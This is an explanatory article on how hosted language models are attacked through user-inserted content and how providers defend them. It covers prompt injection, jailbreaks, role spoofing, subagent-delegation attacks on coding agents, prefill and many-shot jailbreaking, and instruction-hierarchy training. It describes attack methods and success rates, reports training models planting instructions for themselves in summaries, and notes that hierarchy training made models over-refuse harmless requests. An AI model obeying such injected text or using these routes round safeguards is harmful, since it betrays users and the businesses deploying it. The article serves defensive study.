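# Securing hosted language models against content that users insert

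## What a hosted model reads, and who can write it

A large language model is a program that continues text. A hosted model runs on the computers of a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that sells access to the model over the internet. People use the model through the provider's own chat site or through an application that a separate business, the developer, has built on it. Whoever types into either one is the user. The model receives everything users enter, including the questions they write, the letters they paste in and the documents they upload. Often a stranger wrote the letter or document.

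Some of this text can make a model reveal a secret, misuse a tool or produce something the provider forbids. Providers respond by training models to rank instructions by source, restricting what callers may insert, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. How well these defenses can work depends on the form in which the model receives text.

### Tokens and the context window

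Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a fixed number. In OpenAI's (2025) guide to gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone may download and run, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, and the digit 2 is number 17. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that means stop.

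The context window is everything the model can draw on, apart from its training, as it writes a reply. It includes the reply in progress and has a maximum length. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for its current models. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages. Standing instructions, messages, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results all count toward the limit.

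### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online lamp shop builds a support assistant on a provider's model. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, the shop tells the model to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and offer the discount code LAMP20 only when a parcel is more than a week late. The model can also call two tools on the shop's computers, one to look up an order and one to change its delivery address.

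A customer asks where her lamp is, and the assistant asks for the order number. She sends the number, pastes in an email that seems to come from the courier, and asks what it means. The model calls the lookup tool, which returns the dispatch date, a three-day delay and a note the courier typed into a free-text field.

The shop's programmers handle these items as separate records, each with a role, a label such as "user" or "tool" that identifies the source of the text for the model. Before the model runs, the provider's software joins the records using a chat template, a fixed pattern of reserved tokens and role names. In the gpt-oss template, token 200006 opens a message and is followed by the role name. Token 200008 marks the start of the content, and 200007 closes the message. The template has five roles: "system", for settings such as the date; "developer", for what most people call the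 system prompt; "user"; "assistant"; and "tool".

Under this template, the whole lamp conversation is a single sequence of tokens. It starts with the settings, followed by the shop's rules, including LAMP20, and the descriptions of the two tools. Next come the customer's question, the assistant's reply, her second message with the email inside it, the call to the lookup tool, and the result. Markers separate the messages. The sequence ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

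Commercial interfaces hide this step. In *Claude*, a note from November 2023, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI accepted the parts of a prompt in separate fields, then joined them into a single stream with special tokens. Anthropic used a simpler design at the time, treating whatever text came before the marker of the first human turn as the system prompt.

A role label records the channel that delivered a piece of text, which may be little evidence of who wrote it. The courier's email is labeled "user" because the customer pasted it. The courier's note and the date of dispatch are both labeled "tool", although an outsider typed the note and the shop's own system produced the date.

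### Who can write each part

Many of the interfaces that developers use are stateless, meaning that the provider's computers keep nothing of the conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default, with the caller resending the full history each time and able to write earlier assistant messages itself. OpenAI also describes each request for text as independent and stateless. The shop could therefore send a history in which the assistant has already promised a refund, and the model would continue as if it had made that promise. Developers have honest reasons to write such turns, for instance to show the model a sample of the answers they want.

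Both companies also offer to store the conversation. OpenAI can keep it under an identifier, and it saves individual responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Anthropic has a beta version in which the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Anthropic has also begun to limit which parts of the conversation history a caller may rewrite.

In the lamp shop, the caller is the shop's server, and the customer has no direct access to the history. But if the shop's web page keeps the conversation in her browser and the server forwards whatever the browser returns, she can rewrite the assistant's earlier turns or invent a lookup result showing that her parcel is a month late. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building such applications, warns developers about histories from untrusted sources. Removing an unfinished tool call from the end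 of the history stops the application from executing it directly, but injected text and forged tool results elsewhere still reach the model.

| Part of the sequence | Who can write it in the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Template and role markers | The provider |
| The provider's own settings and notices | The provider |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop |
| Customer's messages | The customer; the shop's server, before it forwards them |
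| Pasted email | Its sender; the customer, before she pastes it |
| Earlier assistant turns | The model; the shop's server; the customer, if her browser holds the history |
| Lookup result | The shop's order system; the courier, in the note; the customer, if her browser holds the history |
| Summary of a long conversation | The model |

The last row is there because long conversations outgrow the context window. Some providers then have the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, which they call compaction. Instructions can enter the conversation through these summaries. In 2026, Willison drew attention to a report in which OpenAI described models in training that had planted instructions for themselves this way.

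None of the parties sees the whole sequence. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the layers of provider, developer and user instructions a "prompt stack" and notes that the people who write one layer often cannot see the constraints in another. Users see the least. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and its survey of 109 people found a strong wish for more openness. The lamp customer does not know that LAMP20 exists, and the shop may not know what settings or notices the provider has added around its rules.

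Only the provider can choose the template or change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. It can also place filters around the model that developers cannot switch off. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, which are separate models that look for particular violations of its rules, and has people review cases. A shop can filter and log its own traffic, but only the provider has records from every application that uses its model and can close a developer's account.

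### Injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model obey instructions the text's source had no authority to give. The injection is direct if the user writes the text and indirect if it arrives in third-party content, which is anything someone else wrote that reaches the model through the user, a search or a tool. A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get output the provider's rules forbid. In the lamp shop, the three have different attackers and victims, though they can look alike on the screen.

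Suppose first that the customer tries direct injection. Her parcel is three days late, so she does not qualify for the discount. She writes a message styled as a notice from the shop's management, telling the assistant to reveal its instructions. If the model complies, she gets the discount code, LAMP20, at the shop's expense. Willison documented real leaks of this kind in September 2022, when a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, built to reply to posts about remote work, revealed its instructions to people who asked in the right way.

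In an indirect injection, the customer unknowingly passes on instructions that an attacker wrote. The email she pasted came from a thief, who hid a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to send the lamp to another address. She cannot see the line, but it enters the token sequence with the rest of the email. If the model calls the address tool, she loses her lamp and the shop probably has to replace it. Anthropic describes the same attack on an assistant that reads a user's mail, where an apparent vendor enquiry contains invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outsider.

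A jailbreak need not involve the shop's interests. A customer might get the model to write working malware, which the provider refuses to everyone, by presenting the request as fiction. The shop pays for the tokens, but the people at risk are those whose computers the malware later attacks. The customer could also try the same request on the provider's own site, where no shop is involved.

Writers classify these attacks differently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* instead sorts attacks by adversary, and groups jailbreaks with direct injection because the user is the attacker in both. Willison's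 test is better for finding the flaw in an application's design, while Anthropic's grouping is more useful for deciding how to respond, since closing the account of a user who pasted a poisoned email would punish the victim. The categories also overlap. For example, a user who obtains malware by forging an announcement from the provider that its rules no longer apply has committed both a direct injection and a jailbreak.

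### The comparison with SQL injection

Developers used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, by joining their instructions to a user's text in one string. Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble found that the user's text could override the developer's instructions, and reported this to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. The report stayed private until September, when Cefalu described it in a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (2022).

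By then Riley Goodside had shown the flaw in public. On 11 September Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the public release. The name "prompt injection" spread through a 12 September post by Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, although Willison (2025) pointed out that a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva had used it that May.

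Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's entry between quotation marks inside a command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the data early, and the database runs the rest of the entry as part of the command. Escaping prevents this by rewriting the visitor's quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. A parameterised query is safer still. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value to fill the gap, so the database cannot run the text as part of the command.

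This works because a database acts only on what its grammar marks as a command, so keeping the boundary intact is enough. An attack on a language model can succeed even when the boundary holds. A provider's software can turn a typed imitation of a role marker into ordinary characters, so that the reserved tokens appear only where the template puts them. Anthropic advises developers to wrap outside text in JSON, a data format with strict quotation rules, so that an attacker cannot close the quotation and break out. Both steps protect the boundary, but the model still uses every token inside the quotation to compute the next one, so an instruction there can affect the output just as one outside can.

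Attempted repairs support this. Goodside proposed JSON quotation within a day or so of the first examples. Brian Mastenbrook got past it with quoted text that imitated a finished translation and then gave new directions for the next one. OpenAI already had a model that took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, much like a parameterised query, but injections in the input worked on it too. Willison at first hoped that some version of that design would work, but by April 2023 he judged this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

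David C reaches a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Because a model predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is a strong argument against expecting formatting to fix the problem, but a weaker one against training, because a model might learn a distinction that its architecture does not supply.

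Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models had learned to tell roles apart by their markers. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that only the markers distinguished one role from another. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct markers and 83 per cent with the markers removed. It still scored 85 per cent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, because its style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model with tools send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes found least role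 confusion to 70 per cent where they found most. These results show that correct markers don't guarantee that a model will read roles correctly. However, probes need access to a model's internals, so the readings come from open models such as gpt-oss-20b, and a provider's newest closed model may do better.

David C advises treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider can always trick into doing something, and limiting what it can do. The lamp shop can follow this advice with little effort. It can take LAMP20 out of the system prompt and let ordinary software issue the code when the order record shows a delay of more than a week. It can disable the address tool whenever outside text is in the context window, or have the customer confirm each change on a separate page. An injection may still fool the model, but the attacker gains much less.

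These precautions protect the code and the parcel, and the shop can take them without the provider's help. They don't control what the assistant writes, so it may still produce the malware or tell the customer something false that costs her money. The provider's own conduct matters here, and it raises three separate questions: what the provider does with the text that users insert, what it can guarantee about the output when any text in the context window may influence the next token, and who is responsible if the output does harm. The responsible party could be the provider, the shop, the customer who typed the request, or the stranger who wrote the email.

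## OpenAI's ranking of instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to resolve conflicts between instructions according to a ranking of their sources. It calls this ranking the chain of command and describes it in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority, plus a class of text that has none. OpenAI updated the document again on 18 August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ranking.

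### The levels of authority

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Example in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Never write working malware |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business that built the application | Offer LAMP20 only when a parcel is over a week late |
| User | The person typing | "Please answer in Spanish" |
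| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can displace | Don't swear |
| No authority | Tool results, attachments, images, quoted text, the model's own earlier replies | The courier's email and note |

The shop's system prompt counts as a developer message in this scheme, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and ranked equal to System. OpenAI then renamed it Root and moved it above System, so that OpenAI's system messages cannot override a root rule. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

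Guidelines are the easiest instructions to override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Overriding a user-level default, such as the one against gratuitous abuse, requires an explicit request.

To apply the ranking, the model should collect every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of the system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the level of the message that contains it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake. It follows the rest, or refuses if it cannot proceed. Lower-level text should not influence how the model interprets higher-level instructions, whether that text is a command to ignore previous instructions, a warning that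 people will die, or a clever argument about what the Spec really means.

OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default. The same rule covers anything in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON, as well as attachments, images and tool outputs. The model may use this content as information but should not follow instructions in it unless someone with authority has told it to.

### The ranking in the lamp shop

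Suppose the shop's assistant runs on an OpenAI model. If the customer types a demand for LAMP20 and presents it as a notice from the shop's management, it has only a user's authority because it arrives in a user message. The demand conflicts with the shop's rule about late parcels, so the assistant should refuse it. If she asks for an answer in Spanish, the assistant should comply because no higher-ranking instruction forbids it.

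The courier's note in the lookup result has no authority, so the assistant can report the delay it describes but should ignore any order in it. The pasted email is harder to handle because she put no quotation marks around it and it is labeled "user". OpenAI asks the model to work out where the pasted text begins and treat it as if she had quoted it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The model should write the summary the user wanted and ask whether the user meant the last line. The lamp assistant should likewise explain the courier's email and change the delivery address only if she confirms.

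Sometimes a user wants the model to follow a document. Say the customer bought the lamp for her office, uploads a sheet from her accounts department, and asks the assistant to follow it when summarising her order. The sheet has no authority of its own, but her request gives it the authority of an ordinary user instruction. If the sheet requires the order number first and dates in a certain format, the assistant should write the summary that way. If the sheet also calls for LAMP20, the assistant should refuse that part, because the customer has no authority to ask for it herself.

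A line in the sheet that redirects the parcel to a warehouse is harder to judge. The user could have given that instruction herself, and her accounts department may have meant it, but a thief could also have added it. OpenAI tells the model to ask before following an instruction that might be intended but could have serious side effects.

Since October 2025 OpenAI has also allowed some tool outputs to gain authority without an explicit request. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature presumably wants the model to follow the project's own instruction files. The Spec advises trusting a file in the current project more than one in a downloads folder, and not trusting a random web page at all. To comply with the Spec, a model therefore has to infer which instructions in a file the user would want it to follow, rather than ignore them all. An attacker can try to manipulate that inference.

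### Training a model to follow it

OpenAI researchers first described how to train a model this way in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and user messages should outrank third-party content.

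OpenAI used two kinds of training data. For instructions that agree with higher ones, it split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the ranking. It then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict with higher ones, it trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower instruction. OpenAI assumed that every instruction on a web page conflicted, which is simpler than the judgment the Model Spec now requires.

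The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to theft of the system prompt by 63 per cent and to jailbreaks by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem at OpenAI with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They wanted to avoid several ways the scores could mislead. A model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because the task is hard. If another model does the grading, the model being trained may learn to fool it. The model being trained can also score well on tests of keeping secrets by refusing anything that mentions a password.

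They defined correct behavior with sets. Let B be the set of allowed replies, which starts as every possible reply. For each role in turn, from system down to tool, let C be the set of replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If B and C overlap, the overlap becomes the new B. If they don't, B stays as it was and the model ignores the conflicting instructions. In the lamp shop, some replies withhold LAMP20 and are in Spanish, so a request for Spanish narrows B. No reply can both withhold the code and print it, so a demand for the code leaves B unchanged.

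Each training task has a simple high-ranking rule, an empty slot for an attack, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The rule might be to include the word "kiwi", to write only valid JSON, or never to reveal a PIN. Harder tasks combine up to six rules. Because the program checks only the high-ranking rule, it gives a valid score whatever the attacker writes in the slot. Another group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses them.

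A second model, the attacker, has no safety training and writes the message that fills the slot. It tests a message on the model being trained, receives a score, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model being trained then trains on the final version. As that model improves, the attacker needs better attacks to succeed. Guo and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing, to preserve the model's other skills.

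The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Across 16 tests, the average share of replies that followed the ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
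| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Harmless requests like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests adapted from TensorTrust, an online attack game | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The training did not make the model refuse more harmless requests overall, but the big gain came on requests that resembled the training tasks, and the TensorTrust score hardly changed. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise refusal, the average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent. The average score for respecting the ranking rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model that did worse on harmless requests.

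The training also made the model less likely to produce content that OpenAI forbids. With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

Finally, 127 paid workers attacked the models by hand and could revise their attempts as often as they liked. Those who beat a model on a type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 per cent against GPT-5-Mini-R, the trained model, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against GPT-5-Mini. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, their success rate fell to 7.1 per cent.

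### More levels than the roles provide

OpenAI's five levels suit a conversation between one shop and one customer. But a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom share the role "user". In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a longer ranking that the prompt itself supplies. They attached a number to each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict.

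Zhang and colleagues' test has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. In 427 of them, the model solves a small programming problem while following style rules, such as whether to indent with spaces or tabs. Each of these tasks has 12 style rules with about ten conflicts among them, and the model should follow six of the rules. It passes only if the program works and follows all six. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from real applications. None of the instructions is a disguised attack, so the test measures how well models rank instructions when nobody is trying to fool them.

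The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent. OpenAI had reported more than 99 per cent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as protecting a system prompt. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because breaking one of many rules fails the whole task. But checks by Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers suggest that a model could pass at least 80 per cent.

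Another experiment varied the number of levels while keeping the number of winning rules fixed. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, from the easiest version, which had six levels, to the hardest, which had 12. The six-level version contained no conflicts, so conflicts in the harder version may have contributed as much to the drop as the extra levels did.

GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 per cent of the coding tasks with its reasoning turned off and 60.9 per cent with it set to high. Notation also affected the results, though it shouldn't have. When Zhang and colleagues switched to scores in which the higher number takes precedence, GPT-5.4's result on the same tasks fell by 8.4 points.

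The models probably did poorly partly because nobody had trained them for this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels. Newer models may do better, especially those that reason at length. For now, if the lamp shop puts rules from its head office, its regional manager and its holiday campaign into one system prompt and numbers them by importance, the model probably won't follow that numbering as reliably as it follows the ranking of roles.

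### Software that attaches the wrong label

The ranking also depends on correct role labels, many of which the application's software assigns. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines six coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files, write code and run commands on a user's computer. They include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. All six broadly rank system text above user text and user text above tool results, although Anthropic describes its ranking as non-strict.

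Each agent received an innocent request to set up a to-do application from a folder in which an attacker had planted files. The attacker had 13 goals, such as stealing a secret key, deleting a database or opening the computer to remote control. When the planted instructions stayed in a file, they entered the context window as a tool result, and most of the agents ignored them. The researchers tried three known kinds of injection, with ten attempts for each. None achieved any of the goals on Codex, Claude Code or Kimi, and the most successful achieved seven of the 13 on Gemini CLI.

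The new attack got the agent to delegate part of the job to a subagent, another instance of a model with its own context window. The agent's software put the delegated text into the subagent's context window as a user message, which gave the attacker's words the user's authority when they had started with none. This attack achieved all 13 goals on all six agents within ten attempts per goal. When the agents could act without review, the average success rate per attempt ranged from 32 per cent on Claude Code to 100 per cent on Codex.

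Three of the agents offer a model that reviews risky actions before they run as a further safeguard. The reviewers blocked all the older attacks, but the new attack still reached all 13 of its goals. In one case the reviewer rated an action as high risk but approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

Other features mislabel text in the same way. An agent can store a goal or schedule a task, and its software later presents the stored words as a message from the user. He and colleagues tested four such arrangements and achieved all 13 goals in each. They also had attacker-written text installed as a subagent's standing instructions, which rank above the user's. When those instructions made the harmful purpose plain, Claude Code refused every time, and the other five agents each completed seven to 13 goals. When a separate file hid the purpose, all six agents completed all 13.

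The label may not explain the whole difference, because a subagent starts a new conversation, which may not include the suspicious file that the request came from. The subagent then has less evidence that the request is suspect. Either way, training models to follow the ranking better would not solve the problem, because a model that followed the chain of command perfectly would still obey what looks like a request from its user.

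The lamp shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds a second assistant for late parcels, and its server passes on the first assistant's summary as a user message. If the summary repeats an instruction from the courier's note, that instruction has the same authority as one from the customer. The shop's programmers can prevent this by passing on the summary as quoted text with a record of its source.

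### A learned tendency or a boundary

The main objection to OpenAI's approach is that training makes a model tend to follow the ranking but, unlike a parameterised query, does not guarantee that inserted text won't be treated as a command. A trained model may therefore obey one attack even after resisting many others.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why training leaves models open to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. A model could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine role marker, which outsiders cannot forge. But in ordinary conversations, short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. So a model that guesses from style, or from anything that resembles a marker, will be right nearly all the time in training, and its mistakes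 will appear only when someone tries to deceive it.

Researchers planted requests in tool results, imitating the style and layout of a user's message. They then compared how often models carried out these requests and the same requests from a real user. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, the planted requests succeeded at 63 to 104 per cent of the rate for genuine ones. Claude Opus 5 carried out slightly more of the planted requests (29.7 per cent) than of the genuine ones (28.6 per cent). In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent.

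These conditions favored the attacker, who could insert any characters without the software escaping them. He and colleagues also tried an imitation of this kind against coding agents, and it mostly failed. Their attacks all required the agent to run plainly malicious code, which may have made the agents less likely to comply. Edelman and colleagues' tests are probably closer to an attack with an ordinary goal, such as changing a delivery address.

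Edelman and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist text that imitates a user's style, but it remained vulnerable to text that imitates the layout. This supports the objection, since training against one kind of deception did not protect the model against another.

OpenAI does not claim that its ranking is a security boundary. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and accepts that the company's models do not yet fully meet it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The case for the ranking is that it lowers the risk and makes failures measurable. Guo and colleagues' results support the claim about risk well, because the workers who attacked the trained model had a financial incentive to try hard but succeeded about a third as often.

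The claim about measurement is partly right, because a published ranking lets anyone identify a failure. If the lamp assistant obeys the courier's note, it breaks a written rule, and testers can count how often that happens. OpenAI has released tests for as much of the Spec as it could cover.

But a score describes only the attacks in the test. GPT-5-Mini-R scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal injection test, which used a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The tests also differ in what they cover. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, one of the broader earlier tests, supplies tool calls in advance instead of letting the model choose them.

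A lower success rate gives less protection when the attacker can try more often. The paid workers broke through GPT-5-Mini-R on about 0.4 per cent of their attempts, down from 1.5 per cent before training. If a thief sent the same courier email to 10,000 of the lamp shop's customers, every customer pasted it into the assistant, and the same rates held, about 40 parcels would go to the thief instead of 150.

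## Anthropic's limits on rewriting a conversation's history

OpenAI's chain of command gives a model's own earlier replies no authority, but they still affect what the model writes next. A caller who writes those replies can therefore steer the model without giving it an instruction. Anthropic used to recommend that developers do this by writing the start of a reply, but it has since blocked the practice on its newer models. It has also begun to check whether callers have altered the conversation around the model's reasoning.

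### Why invented replies weaken refusals

Each new token depends partly on the reply so far, so the first few words determine much of the rest. Replies that open with agreement usually go on to help, while an opening apology usually leads to a refusal. A prefill is an opening for the model's reply that the caller writes. If a caller requests something forbidden and prefills a sentence of agreement, the model starts writing after the point where it would normally have refused.

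*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured the effect of prefilling on small open models. It counted an attack as successful if a separate model judged that the new text carried out the harmful request. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, a fixed prefill raised the success rate from 1.9 to 65.2 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 to 82.7 per cent on Gemma 4 E4B, and from 0 to 77.3 per cent on Qwen3.5-4B. With prefills of 500 tokens, the rate was above 90 per cent on all three.

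The researchers then looked for the cause with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words from its vocabulary. They treated words such as "sorry" and "cannot" as a refusal signal, and words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" as a harmfulness signal. Both signals weakened during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with a harmless request, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level. The model's internal activity still marked the request as harmful after most of its tendency to refuse was gone.

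Complete invented exchanges can have a similar effect. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behavior before the real request. The demonstrations can take the form of a conversation in which an assistant answers a series of forbidden questions. An attacker doesn't need access to the real history, because the invented conversation fits inside one long user message. The attack became practical when providers enlarged their context windows, and it worked on leading closed models of the time. The paper includes results for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

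Anil and colleagues found that the attack grows more effective according to a power law, up to hundreds of exchanges. One of their measures was the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, which is zero when the reply is certain and rises as it becomes less likely. Under a simple power law, this number is about C/nᵃ, where n is the number of invented exchanges and C and a are constants. In a hypothetical case where a is one half, each fourfold increase in n halves the negative log-likelihood. If a harmful reply had a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four exchanges, its probability would be 1 in 100 after 16, 1 in 10 after 64, and nearly 1 in 3 after 256.

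Rylan Schaeffer, one of the study's researchers, writes that fine-tuning the models against the attack only raised the number of exchanges it needed. The scaling law stayed the same, so an attacker who could fit enough exchanges into the prompt could still succeed. Learning from harmless examples often followed the same kind of law, which suggests that removing the weakness entirely might also damage the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. These figures are for old models. Newer ones may resist the attack better, but a context window of a million tokens also lets the attacker include far more exchanges.

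### From recommended technique to error

Developers had ordinary uses for prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, documentation from the time of Claude 2.1, describes a developer who asks for a product's name, size, price and color in JSON and prefills an opening brace. Claude writes the rest of the JSON and skips the introductory sentence that would cause errors in the developer's program. Anthropic also suggested prefills for keeping Claude in character during role-play.

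Anthropic gave much the same advice for Claude 3.5. One example in its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* asks Claude for its favorite color and prefills the start of an answer naming green, leaving Claude to supply the reasons. This harmless example relies on the same tendency as the jailbreak.

Anthropic later limited prefill to requests without extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rejects any request that ends with a prefilled assistant message. Older models still accept prefills.

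The reason given in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is that newer models are intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic does not cite jailbreaks there, although the change closes one route to them. It offers a replacement for each common use:

| Former use of prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Force a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a format the developer defines |
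| Skip the introductory sentence | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Avoid an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user message |
| Resume an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the last words and asks Claude to continue |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | The same reminder in a user message, or from a tool |

The ban applies only to the last message. Callers may still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so anyone who controls the lamp shop's history can invent a complete reply, add a user message after it, and send both to Claude.

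### Whether models notice forged replies

Interface rules would matter less if models could recognise words they had not written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,527 trivial choices, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven ways and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, presented as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

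The researchers recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it said that someone else had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on the method, and never attributed its own text to someone else. It often returned to its usual choice without identifying the forgery. When the inserted text was forged reasoning, it returned to its usual choice 48.6 per cent of the time.

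Much of the models' resistance to inserted text may reflect strong preferences more than recognition of forgery. Models resisted far more often when the text opposed their usual choice than when it supported it. Recognition also depended on superficial clues. In one experiment, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as evidence, and removing them changed its answers substantially. In a test with records of programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

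Models almost never pointed out unprompted that a reply was not theirs. Of the 14 models that researchers asked to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Stronger prompts helped a lot, and with the best one Opus 4.5 identified 95 per cent of forged reasoning. But warning models in advance also produced more false alarms, which would be a nuisance for developers who write sample replies for legitimate reasons.

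Yang and colleagues' defense, J-Anchor, does not need the model to recognise a forgery. It records the refusal and harmfulness signals at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model processes the prefill. If these signals suggest a harmful request, J-Anchor sets a target level for the refusal signal and adjusts the model's internal activity whenever the signal drops below it, both during the prefill and as the model writes.

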